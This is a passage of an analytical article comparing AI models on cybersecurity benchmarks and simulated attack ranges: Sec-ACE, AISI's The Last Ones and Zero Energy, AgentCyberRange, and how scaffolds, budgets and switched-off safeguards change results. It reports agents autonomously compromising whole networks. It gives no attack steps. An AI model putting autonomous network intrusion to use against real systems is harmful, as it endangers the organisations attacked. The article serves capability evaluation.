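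Simbian sells AI agents for this kind of work, and its founder and chief executive, Kumar, is one of the paper's three authors. In its announcement, Simbian concludes that models need "a sophisticated harness" and says it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but it doesn't give the data behind that figure. The company benefits if every model fails with a simple scaffold, but it has no obvious reason to want Claude to beat GPT-5, so the pass mark deserves more suspicion than the order of the models.

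### Sec-ACE and its missing scores

Cisco released a much broader test, Sec-ACE, in December 2026. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, describe 1,294 challenges in four groups, on which they compared 28 models. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports the best score in each group:

| Type of work | Size | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs | 850 challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
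| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | 229 challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigation of intrusions | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair of real software flaws | 178 challenges | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The best score on Sec-ACE's tasks for threat hunting in Windows records, which are part of its investigation group, was 64.3%. This is far above the few per cent in Simbian's test, but the scores are not comparable because Sec-ACE uses specific questions that indicate what the agent should look for, and its models are about half a year newer.

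The CTFs are not saturated yet, and the models differ widely in value for money. The average cost per challenge ranged from $0.06 to $3.84. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, solved 63.4% of the challenges, more than any of the three most expensive models.

The apparent split in the table, with OpenAI's models better at attack and Anthropic's at defence, may be due to missing scores. Yang and Karbasi have no attack scores for ten of the 28 models, in eight cases because the provider refused offensive tasks or does not offer the model for them. Those ten models have seven of the eight best defence scores. GPT-6 Cyber is therefore the best attacker of 18 models, and only one of the eight best defenders was among the other 17. Sec-ACE shows that GPT-6 Cyber is not the best defender, but not that the best defenders are worse attackers.

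Cisco also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group behind Sec-ACE has released its own language model for security work. *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that another Cisco product uses an Anthropic model to attack customers' AI systems in tests. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the attack and investigation scores, which Cisco checks against fixed answers or completed objectives. The benchmark is open, so others can also rerun the tests. The repair scores depend more on judgement, because a language model decides whether each patch fixes the flaw. Cisco separately reports whether a known attack still works and whether the patched program passes its project's own tests.

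### Is there one ranking of security ability?

Answering this requires scores for the same models on both attack and defence, with few refusals. Kassianik and colleagues' results come close. They tested models on Cybench and on the Splunk log investigation with the same scaffold, changing only the tools. They tested three GPT-5.6 models again after the team's account passed the first tier of OpenAI's user verification, so those models appear twice.

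These repeat tests show how refusals can reverse whether a model scores higher on offense or defense. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 9.4% on Cybench, refusing in 106 of 117 runs, and 91.4% on the investigation. Those scores alone would have suggested that it was very good at defense but could barely attack. In the later tests it scored 87.2% and 78.8%, respectively. Kassianik and colleagues caution that verification may not be the only cause of the change, since OpenAI's systems could also have changed between the tests.

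Thirteen models have scores on both tests under a $2.10 limit, including the later results for the GPT-5.6 models and excluding Claude Fable 5, which refused every Cybench run. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Much of this correlation comes from three weak models that rank last on both tests. Among the other ten, it is only about 0.45, and two unrelated rankings of ten models would agree at least that well about one time in ten. A general ability therefore seems to separate strong models from weak ones, but a strong model's rank in attack is a poor guide to its rank in defence.

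Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example, coming seventh of the thirteen on Cybench but first on the investigation, where it beat GPT-5.5 by 93.9% to 81.0%. Contamination may explain that lead. Without the logs or any other tools, but with the official answers to earlier questions, Opus scored 74.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.1%. Opus led by about 13 points both with and without tools, so its lead may not come from better investigation. Fable, by contrast, rose from 19.9% without tools to 88.4% with them, so it must have found most of its answers by investigating.

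Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's Opus models are strong at this work. Opus 4.6 came first in Simbian's test, which randomizes computer names and addresses to make memorized answers less useful, and Opus 5.5 came first in Sec-ACE's investigations. The evidence that OpenAI's models are better at attack is weaker. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks was well within the margin of error, and many of the models that might have rivaled GPT-6 Cyber have no attack scores on Sec-ACE.

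There is also some reason to expect the two rankings to differ. In a CTF, an agent can usually tell when an attempt has failed, so it helps to keep trying. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per Cybench run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and raising its spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted its score from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the investigation, raising its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 added only 0.9 points. Opus 4.8 got the best score there with 603 tool calls in total, while DeepSeek made 4,450 under the same limit and scored 73.0%. Kassianik and colleagues observe that agents often make extra searches after missing the key piece of evidence, and by then more searching may not help.

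## Results on simulated company and industrial networks

On a cyber range, an agent has to choose which machine to attack next, keep track of what it found on earlier ones and keep working for hours. Models that score within a few points of each other on separate challenges can get very different results on a range. Most public results come from a few ranges that AISI built.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

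The Last Ones, AISI's range of 32 steps and about 20 machines, simulates a small company's network. The steps run from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The designers planted weaknesses in sequence, so that what an agent gains at one step lets it attempt the next. AISI estimates that a run using the full budget of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

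Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs pumps, valves and other machinery, but it also contains ordinary IT systems. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April 2026, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the IT sections. The failure was therefore little evidence about the model's skill at attacking industrial equipment.

### Results from April to July 2026

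Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's April tests. GPT-5.5 was the second, and gentic.news gives its first result as 2 of 10. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview, called a checkpoint, finished it in 6 of 10 runs. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs.

The May post reports three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, up from two, and doesn't explain the change. One extra success could easily be due to chance. However, The Decoder labels the model in the accompanying chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the second figure may come from a different version.

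In July, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, an early sign that models anyone can download could complete a whole simulated attack. TechInformed stresses that the range is vulnerable by design and that the evaluators had given the model its initial access.

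| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete runs | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | spring | 2 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

### Steps reached and networks taken

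Mythos Preview averaged about six more steps per run than Opus 4.6, mostly because it completed three of its ten runs in April. Those ten runs covered about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven stopped at about step 18 on average. Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16 steps, so Mythos Preview's failed runs got only slightly further than a typical Opus 4.6 run.

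This looks more like a model that sometimes gets past an obstacle in the middle of the range and then has little trouble with the remaining steps than one that is a bit better at every step. The averages alone can't confirm that because they don't show where each run stopped, but they do show that an average of 22 steps describes Mythos Preview's runs poorly.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, just ahead of Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Measured by first complete run, it was only about three months behind Mythos Preview. The most capable American models in the same joint assessment averaged 28.5 steps. If their failed runs also stopped near step 18, roughly three in four of their runs would have reached the end, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3.

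The assessment separately tested exploit writing, or turning a software flaw into a usable attack. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on this test, Kimi K3 32.2% and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 24.4%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control of the target system, on 41 tasks, while the American models did so on 20. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones once, despite its much weaker exploit skills. This suggests that finishing the range does not require the skills that most separate the best models, and that a single completion is a low standard.

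Full completion probably matters more to defenders, since an intruder who controls the whole network can do far more harm than one who gets only halfway. But step counts are more useful to testers comparing weaker models, because every model that never finishes would score zero if only full completion counted.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on the release dates of models with similar results. The figures of 4 and 7 months come from different tests of one model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and was then the best open-weight model at these tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. Import AI (2026), a newsletter,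 puts the gap between the two releases at 4.3 months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which makes the lag nearly seven months.

These figures are coarse. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, so the two lags differ by only one Anthropic release. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the July tests, fits the headline result less well. On narrow tasks it was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyberattacks even at its release, so DeepSeek's lag there must have been longer than seven months.

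The lag may be larger on ranges because small differences in reliability compound over a chain of steps, or because ranges require long-term planning, which short tasks hardly test. AISI can't tell from step counts which of these stops a model. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for one particular step, or become less effective as the run grew longer.

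The token budget could be another reason for the difference, but AISI's results on narrow tasks count against it as the main one. Runs on ranges can use up to 40 times as many tokens as the 2.5 million allowed on narrow tasks, and AISI has found that recent models gain most from a higher limit. Yet when it raised the limit on narrow tasks to 50 million and used its full suite, the open models still matched the same closed ones. The difference may also partly reflect which ranges happen to exist, so AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence. It adds that its setup probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to tune prompts or tools for them.

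AISI's newer comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), points to a similar lag. It tests the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The lag is therefore about four months if measured to the model's release, or five if measured to the release of its weights. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

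One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows baseline security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine on it has real-time antivirus software and that its designers disabled the weaker login methods. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while Kimi ran as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing.

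With ten runs each, the models' true success rates could still be tens of percentage points apart. This is a general weakness of the method, because measuring a lag depends on finding a closed model that performs about as well, and fewer runs make such a match easier to find. The method can also show when open models caught up with the closed models of June 2026, but it can't yet show how far they are behind a closed model that no open model has matched, which is the current situation on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

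### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in having no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and use a path that nobody put there, in a network that had gone through threat modelling (a systematic study of how someone might attack it) and a security design review. The designers did not know of a way through, so an agent cannot be sure that each obstacle has a solution, as it can on The Last Ones.

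Three OpenAI models took the test, with these results:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and these figures made the headlines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared the five hours spent attacking the range with the five months spent building it. The time a human team would need to attack the same range would have been a more useful comparison.

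Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin reports that the institute had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

One limitation of the result is that a misconfiguration gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended. They had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that testers can assess breaking in separately from moving around afterwards. Until then, Zero Energy provides much better evidence of how well agents move around inside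 a network than of how well they break in.

The network had automated security controls but nobody monitoring it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search. They had no internet access. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could get the released models to do. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI says it launched with tighter safeguards for riskier security work.

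These conditions do little to weaken the comparison among the three models, as long as all three started from the same position. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the head start, the missing defenders and the absence of safeguards. Comparisons with other companies' models are harder. When AISI published the result on 1 December, it had tested only OpenAI's models and said it expected to test others. A week later, AIAIAI.FYI reported that neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro had finished Zero Energy. But Mythos 5 was several months old by then and not Anthropic's most capable model, so its failure doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in December. If AISI had corrected the misconfiguration in the meantime, the two models tested later would also have faced a harder test.

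### What a jump from none to all can show

The Zero Energy result leaves little doubt that both Astra models are better at this range than GPT-5.6 Sol, but how much better is much less clear. When one model solves every run and another solves none, the success rates don't show whether the first could have solved a far harder network or whether the second was one step short each time. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

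The logistic curve for time horizons shows roughly how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the true success rates on Zero Energy were 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's horizon would then have to be 81 times as long if the curve's steepness *b* is 1, but only three times as long if *b* is 4. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an 81-fold increase takes about two and a half years and a threefold increase about seven and a half months. The two models came out about four months apart. Either progress was faster than that trend, as AISI had already seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, or success on a range like this changes very steeply with skill. Both are probably true, but results from a single range can't separate the two effects.

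Results on shorter tasks suggest that steepness accounts for a good part of the 100-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on separate challenges. On those that simulate network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, they averaged 100% and 85%.

A small difference in reliability at each step could compound into a very large difference in how often agents finish. An agent that succeeds at 94% of steps would get through 32 of them about 14% of the time, while one that never fails would always finish. Zero Energy has no fixed list of steps, so this is only an illustration. The range may instead contain one decisive obstacle, such as having to discover a previously unknown weakness. An agent that could do this would then succeed in every run, and one that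 couldn't would always fail, even if the two were otherwise similar. Under either explanation, the jump would matter to anyone defending a network, since they care whether an attack works, but it wouldn't justify saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is many times as skilled as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Success rates can't distinguish two models that both solve every run, so time and cost are better measures. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. With a time limit, the success rates would have reflected the difference in speed. If the limit had been 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours, would have solved at least half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra would have solved at most half.

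### AgentCyberRange, an open set of ranges

Outside researchers can't rerun the tests on The Last Ones or Zero Energy, because the institute has not released the ranges. Withholding them keeps the solutions out of training data, but readers have to take the results largely on trust. *AgentCyberRange*, by a group at Fudan University, is fully public. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to an attack route. The other 113 are decoys, so an agent has to work out which machines are worth attacking. A separate part of the test covers 110 flaws in 15 web applications.

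On the networks, a success means capturing a machine, which a program verifies by looking for a marker that the agent has left there. The published percentages are multiples of one in 41, so there seem to be 41 machines or privileges to win across the eight ranges. The six systems got these scores when they knew only the address of the entry point:

| Model | Scaffold | Average of three runs | Captured in any of three runs |
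|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 is clearly first and Kimi-2.6 last, but the four systems in between are too close to rank. Claude Opus 4.7's score is less certain than the others because it refused to continue in 12 trials, and the researchers left those trials out of its average. Most of the models ran in their own developers' scaffolds, so the table ranks combinations of model and scaffold.

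GPT-5.5's leads were smaller on the web applications than on the networks. It led Opus 4.7 by less than 2 points on the applications (16.1% to 14.5%) and by nearly 17 on the networks. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 8 points on the applications and over 19 on the networks. AISI's comparison of open and closed models showed the same pattern. Because the two results come from different teams and different targets, they make it more likely that gaps tend to be wider on networks. However, the size of a gap in points depends partly on how hard each set of tasks is.

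GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in some runs but captured less than a third of what was available in *AgentCyberRange*. One reason is time, since *AgentCyberRange* stops each attempt after two hours or 500 steps. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6 used 111 and 104 minutes on average, so the time limit may well have kept them from capturing more. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so under a two-hour limit both Astra models would have scored zero, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

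Agents also failed for reasons that more time might not fix. They spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. In one case, several agents captured a company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords and other information that would have let them move further into the network. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 the layout of each network and its specific weaknesses, its average rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. It still missed more than half of the targets on average, so finding the flaws was not its only difficulty.

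*RangeFactory* (2026) finds a similar weakness across a much larger set of ranges, 1,148 in total, which were assembled automatically from known flaws using 287 attack chains. Agents often got their first foothold but had trouble extending it, which the paper calls a "sustained-compromise gap". Because there are about four ranges per chain, the number of independent targets is closer to 287 than to 1,148, but that is still far more than eight. The ranges are simpler than AISI's, since each attack follows a single path from one machine to the next.

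### Ranges without defenders

The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy have no defenders to notice an intrusion and cut it off, as someone at a real company might. AISI said in April that the lack of defenders and defensive tools made its ranges easier targets than many real networks, and that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy added better security controls but no security team.

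Yet its designers also want people to read the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", in the words that Thesis9 quotes. The two positions are compatible. The result is a floor for what the models can do on that network or one like it, because they might have solved a harder version, and better prompts or a larger budget could only have helped. But it is not a floor for what they can do against a network with an active security team, because detection could stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Even models that succeed in every run without defenders could have almost any success rate with them.

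Some evidence suggests that defenders would hinder these agents. Several of the networks in *AgentCyberRange* have antivirus software, honeypots (fake services meant to attract and expose intruders) or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious behaviour. Agents could adapt when antivirus software removed their tools, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which would have helped a human team find them. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on challenges that involve evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved at the skill that Zero Energy tested least. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but still considers the model a meaningful risk to real systems.

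The objection that undefended ranges overstate real-world ability therefore seems right for companies that watch their networks closely, but weaker for the many organisations that don't. Someone attacking a company with no one on duty at night faces conditions fairly similar to those in Zero Energy, apart from the extra access at the start.

Defenders could change the gap between models as well as lower every score. On the undefended range, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved every completed run, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. Suppose a security team has a constant chance per hour of detecting an intruder and misses half of all intrusions lasting 15.4 hours. It would then miss about 15% of those lasting 42.6 hours. If the two models were equally noisy, their tie would become a gap of about 35 percentage points. If the faster model were noisier, the gap could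 shrink or reverse.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) puts an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same network, where the defender can inspect every part and add protections during the attack. Tests of this kind are still rare. The researchers first tried three models as attackers without a defender, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain a multi-step attack at every level of difficulty. They therefore used it in every contest between attacker and defender, so the experiment can show how a defence affects one model but not whether it would change the ranking of several.

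## How tools, scaffolds, budgets and safeguards change the gap

Testers choose an agent's tools, instructions and budget, and whether its safety filters stay on. Any of these choices can help one model more than another. The most useful evidence on their effects comes from experiments that keep the tasks fixed and change only these settings.

### Ten models on NYU CTF Bench

NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of CSAW, a student hacking competition. In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from seven providers on all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%. Gemini 3 Flash offered the best value at $0.05 per solve.

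Merves and colleagues studied an extended version of D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan. They used a factorial design, which tests settings in combination to show whether the effect of one depends on another. Agents working from Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, here with more than 100 tools installed, scored 9.5 points higher than agents working from the general-purpose Ubuntu. This difference amounts to 19 challenges, compared with 14 between the two best models.

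Tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores when the machine was well equipped, and so did an auto-prompter, which has a model write the agent's opening instructions. In *D-CIPHER* (2025), which introduced the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved less of the benchmark with the auto-prompter (19%) than without it (22%), although a difference of six challenges is weak evidence on its own. Splitting the work between a stronger and a weaker model didn't help either.

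None of this settles whether the order of the models would survive a change of scaffold. Suppose the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* is

*a*ₘ + *b*ₛ + *c*ₘₛ,

where *a* is the model's general strength, *b* is the help that the scaffold gives every model, and *c* is how well this model suits this scaffold. The gap between models 1 and 2 is then

(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*c*₁ₛ − *c*₂ₛ).

The term *b* cancels out, so if Kali raised every model's score by 9.5 points, every gap would stay the same. The order changes only if the differences in fit outweigh the difference in strength. Merves and colleagues caution that their scores partly reflect *c*, each model's compatibility with the tools and programming interfaces. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), an early test of 14 models in 80 configurations, found that results varied greatly with subtle changes to prompts and environments.

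The 7-point gap could also be partly due to chance. If each model tried each challenge once, the gap's standard error would be about 4 points under the assumptions used earlier for paired comparisons. Opus 4.5 is probably better than Gemini 3 Pro in this scaffold, but even that is somewhat uncertain.

Some of the 200 challenges may be unsolvable for any model. *CTFusion* (2026) found challenges with missing files or links to unavailable addresses, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) left out eight that would not start reliably. Such challenges lower every score but barely affect the gap. If no model could solve those eight, leaving them out would raise scores of 59% and 52% to 61% and 54%.

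Comparisons over time are harder to interpret because the model and the scaffold usually change together. According to *CyberEvolver*, the best result in the original NYU CTF Bench paper was 5%, by GPT-4. The rise to 59% combines better models with better scaffolds. The same problem affects the comparison in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In 2025, its participants struggled with the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a leading chatbot. People without security expertise can now solve all of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. That is important evidence about what novices can do, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the model.

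### Purpose-built agents against Claude Code

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested whether a scaffold designed for hacking would beat one designed for general programming. They built three hacking scaffolds and compared them with Claude Code on 30 web challenges that have no official public solutions. The simplest scaffold has a single "executor" that does everything. The next adds an evaluator that can reject a proposed action before it runs, and the last adds a planner that explores the target and writes a plan for the others.

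| Model | Scaffold | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Executor | 9 of 30 | not given | $1.43 | 162 s |
| GPT-5 | Executor | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| GPT-5 | Executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| GPT-5 | Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 926 s |
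| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 285 s |

The four-way tie at 19 of 30 challenges is a little misleading. The purpose-built agents had three tries at each challenge, while Claude Code had only one because it kept reaching its usage limit. On single runs, GPT-5 succeeded 50% to 59% of the time and Claude Code 63%. With so few challenges, that difference could easily be chance, but two more tries could have raised Claude Code's total and could not have lowered it.

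Changing GPT-5's scaffold affected its reliability and cost, but not how many challenges it could solve at all. In the simplest scaffold, GPT-5 solved ten more challenges than GPT-4.1. The experiment can't show whether the models would rank the same in a different scaffold, because GPT-4.1 ran only in the simplest one and Opus 4.5 ran only in Claude Code.

The shared ceiling is partly due to a missing tool. Three of the challenges require a web browser, which none of the agents had, so every model was bound to fail them, and any gap in skill on those tasks was hidden. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the ceiling reflects fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but it was measured on models from 2025, and only two of them reached it.

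*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 120 vulnerable systems, in which Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 substantially outperformed all the earlier purpose-built systems. The researchers then added a conventional planning program, which keeps a list of established facts and works out which actions they allow. The language model carries out the chosen action, and the planner adds the results to its list. This raised the success rate by more than 20% and cut time and cost by more than half. A general-purpose agent can therefore be a strong baseline but not the best available scaffold.

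### Does the architecture matter more than the model?

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) comes closer to a full answer by testing each of three models with each of five scaffolds. Each pairing was run on 20 small programs with one main flaw apiece, once with access to the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs. A run counted as a success if the agent named the right kind of flaw and an automated check confirmed that the attack worked.

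Success ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% across architectures, but only from 47.5% (Claude Opus 4) to 52.0% (Kimi K2) across models, with GPT-5.2 at 50.0%. The range across architectures was about six times as wide, but much of the best architecture's lead came from a larger budget. It ran three agents separately and kept the best result, spending about 9 cents per run (cost per success multiplied by success rate). A single agent spent 3 cents per run and succeeded 50.8% of the time. The worst architecture tested only its top guess, which helps explain its low success rate.

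The range of models and targets also matters. Every agent failed on the same four of the 20 programs, even with the source code, and every agent solved two others with or without it, so these six programs could not show much difference between the models. Three models of similar ability will also differ less than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did. Bouchari and colleagues found a large model effect and a small scaffold effect, while David and Gervais found the reverse, and both results depend on which models and scaffolds they compared.

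The three models scored too close together for David and Gervais to rank them, so they could not test whether a ranking would hold. The order of the architectures changed with access to source code. With it, a hybrid of two coordinated branches beat the single agent by 71.7% to 68.3%, and without it the single agent led by 33.3% to 31.7%. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

In David and Gervais's tests, access to source code raised the overall success rate from 32.7% to 67.0%. The news site CyberScoop reports that XBOW, which tests software with AI agents, found access to source code less important than interaction with the running program. The findings are compatible because David and Gervais gave their agents a running program both with and without the source code.

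Coordination may matter more on large pieces of software. In an Anthropic experiment that CyberScoop describes, agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, and a swarm that shared information found 266. A comparison like this isolates the effect of coordination only if both groups spend similar amounts. A tester who ran one model as a swarm and another as separate agents would learn very little about the models.

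### Token limits, dollar caps and time limits

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance rose log-linearly with compute, so each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of completed steps. The institute saw no plateau. If one model gains more from each increase than another does, which model ranks higher can depend on the budget the tester chooses.

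The unit of the budget can also reverse an order. Suppose that Cedar, an invented model, costs $10 per million tokens and Elm costs $1. On a set of 100 challenges, they solve these numbers within each token limit:

| Token limit per challenge | Cedar solves | Cedar's maximum cost | Elm solves | Elm's maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 50 | $2 | 20 | $0.20 |
| 500,000 | 70 | $5 | 40 | $0.50 |
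| 2 million | 80 | $20 | 75 | $2 |

Cedar leads at every token limit in the table, by 30 points at 500,000 tokens. But if the tester caps spending at $2 per challenge, Cedar gets 200,000 tokens and solves 50, while Elm gets 2 million and solves 75. Capping dollars instead of tokens shifts the advantage from models that do more with fewer tokens to models with cheap tokens. The dollar ranking can also change whenever prices do. If Cedar's developer cut its price to $1 per million tokens, Cedar would lead by 80 to 75 under the same cap.

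Token limits aren't neutral either, because models divide text into tokens differently. A dollar cap suits buyers, while a token limit is more useful for tracking models over years in which prices fall.

Kassianik and colleagues measured the effect of a dollar cap by replaying finished runs, adding up the spending call by call and marking a run as failed once the total passed $0.80. The agents had no information about their budgets, so the lower cap could not have changed how they paced their spending. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 36 points at $0.80 and by about 20 at $2.10. The lead shrank because GPT-5.5 had solved most of its challenges cheaply, so the extra money helped Opus more.

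A spending cap can also make a strong model look weak. In the same tests, DeepSeek v4 Pro solved 43.9% of Cybench with a cap of $0.75, while the smaller DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80. Pro's runs cost $0.57 on average, so the cap probably stopped many of them. On the log investigation, where both had a cap of $2.10, Pro scored 77.8% and Flash scored 73.0%. Although that is a different task, the result makes the cap a more likely explanation for Pro's low Cybench score than a lack of ability. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* uses a cap of $3 per attempt, so its Cybench scores aren't directly comparable with those of Kassianik and colleagues.

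Time limits favour fast models. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve configurations of Qwen models that run on a single graphics card. The agents had to turn the description of a flaw into an input that crashes the program. The benchmark's own software stops a run after an hour, but the researchers allowed two, because the shorter limit cut off the slowest models disproportionately and would have biased the comparison of model sizes. Compressing a model's weights changed how quickly it solved tasks but not which ones it solved, so a short limit could have made a difference in speed look like a difference in skill.

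On the web challenges of Bouchari and colleagues, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code took less than five minutes on average but cost $1.26, while GPT-5 with the planner took more than 15 minutes and cost $0.59. A strict time limit would have favoured the Opus 4.5 setup, while a strict dollar cap would have favoured the GPT-5 setup.

### ARC-AGI-3

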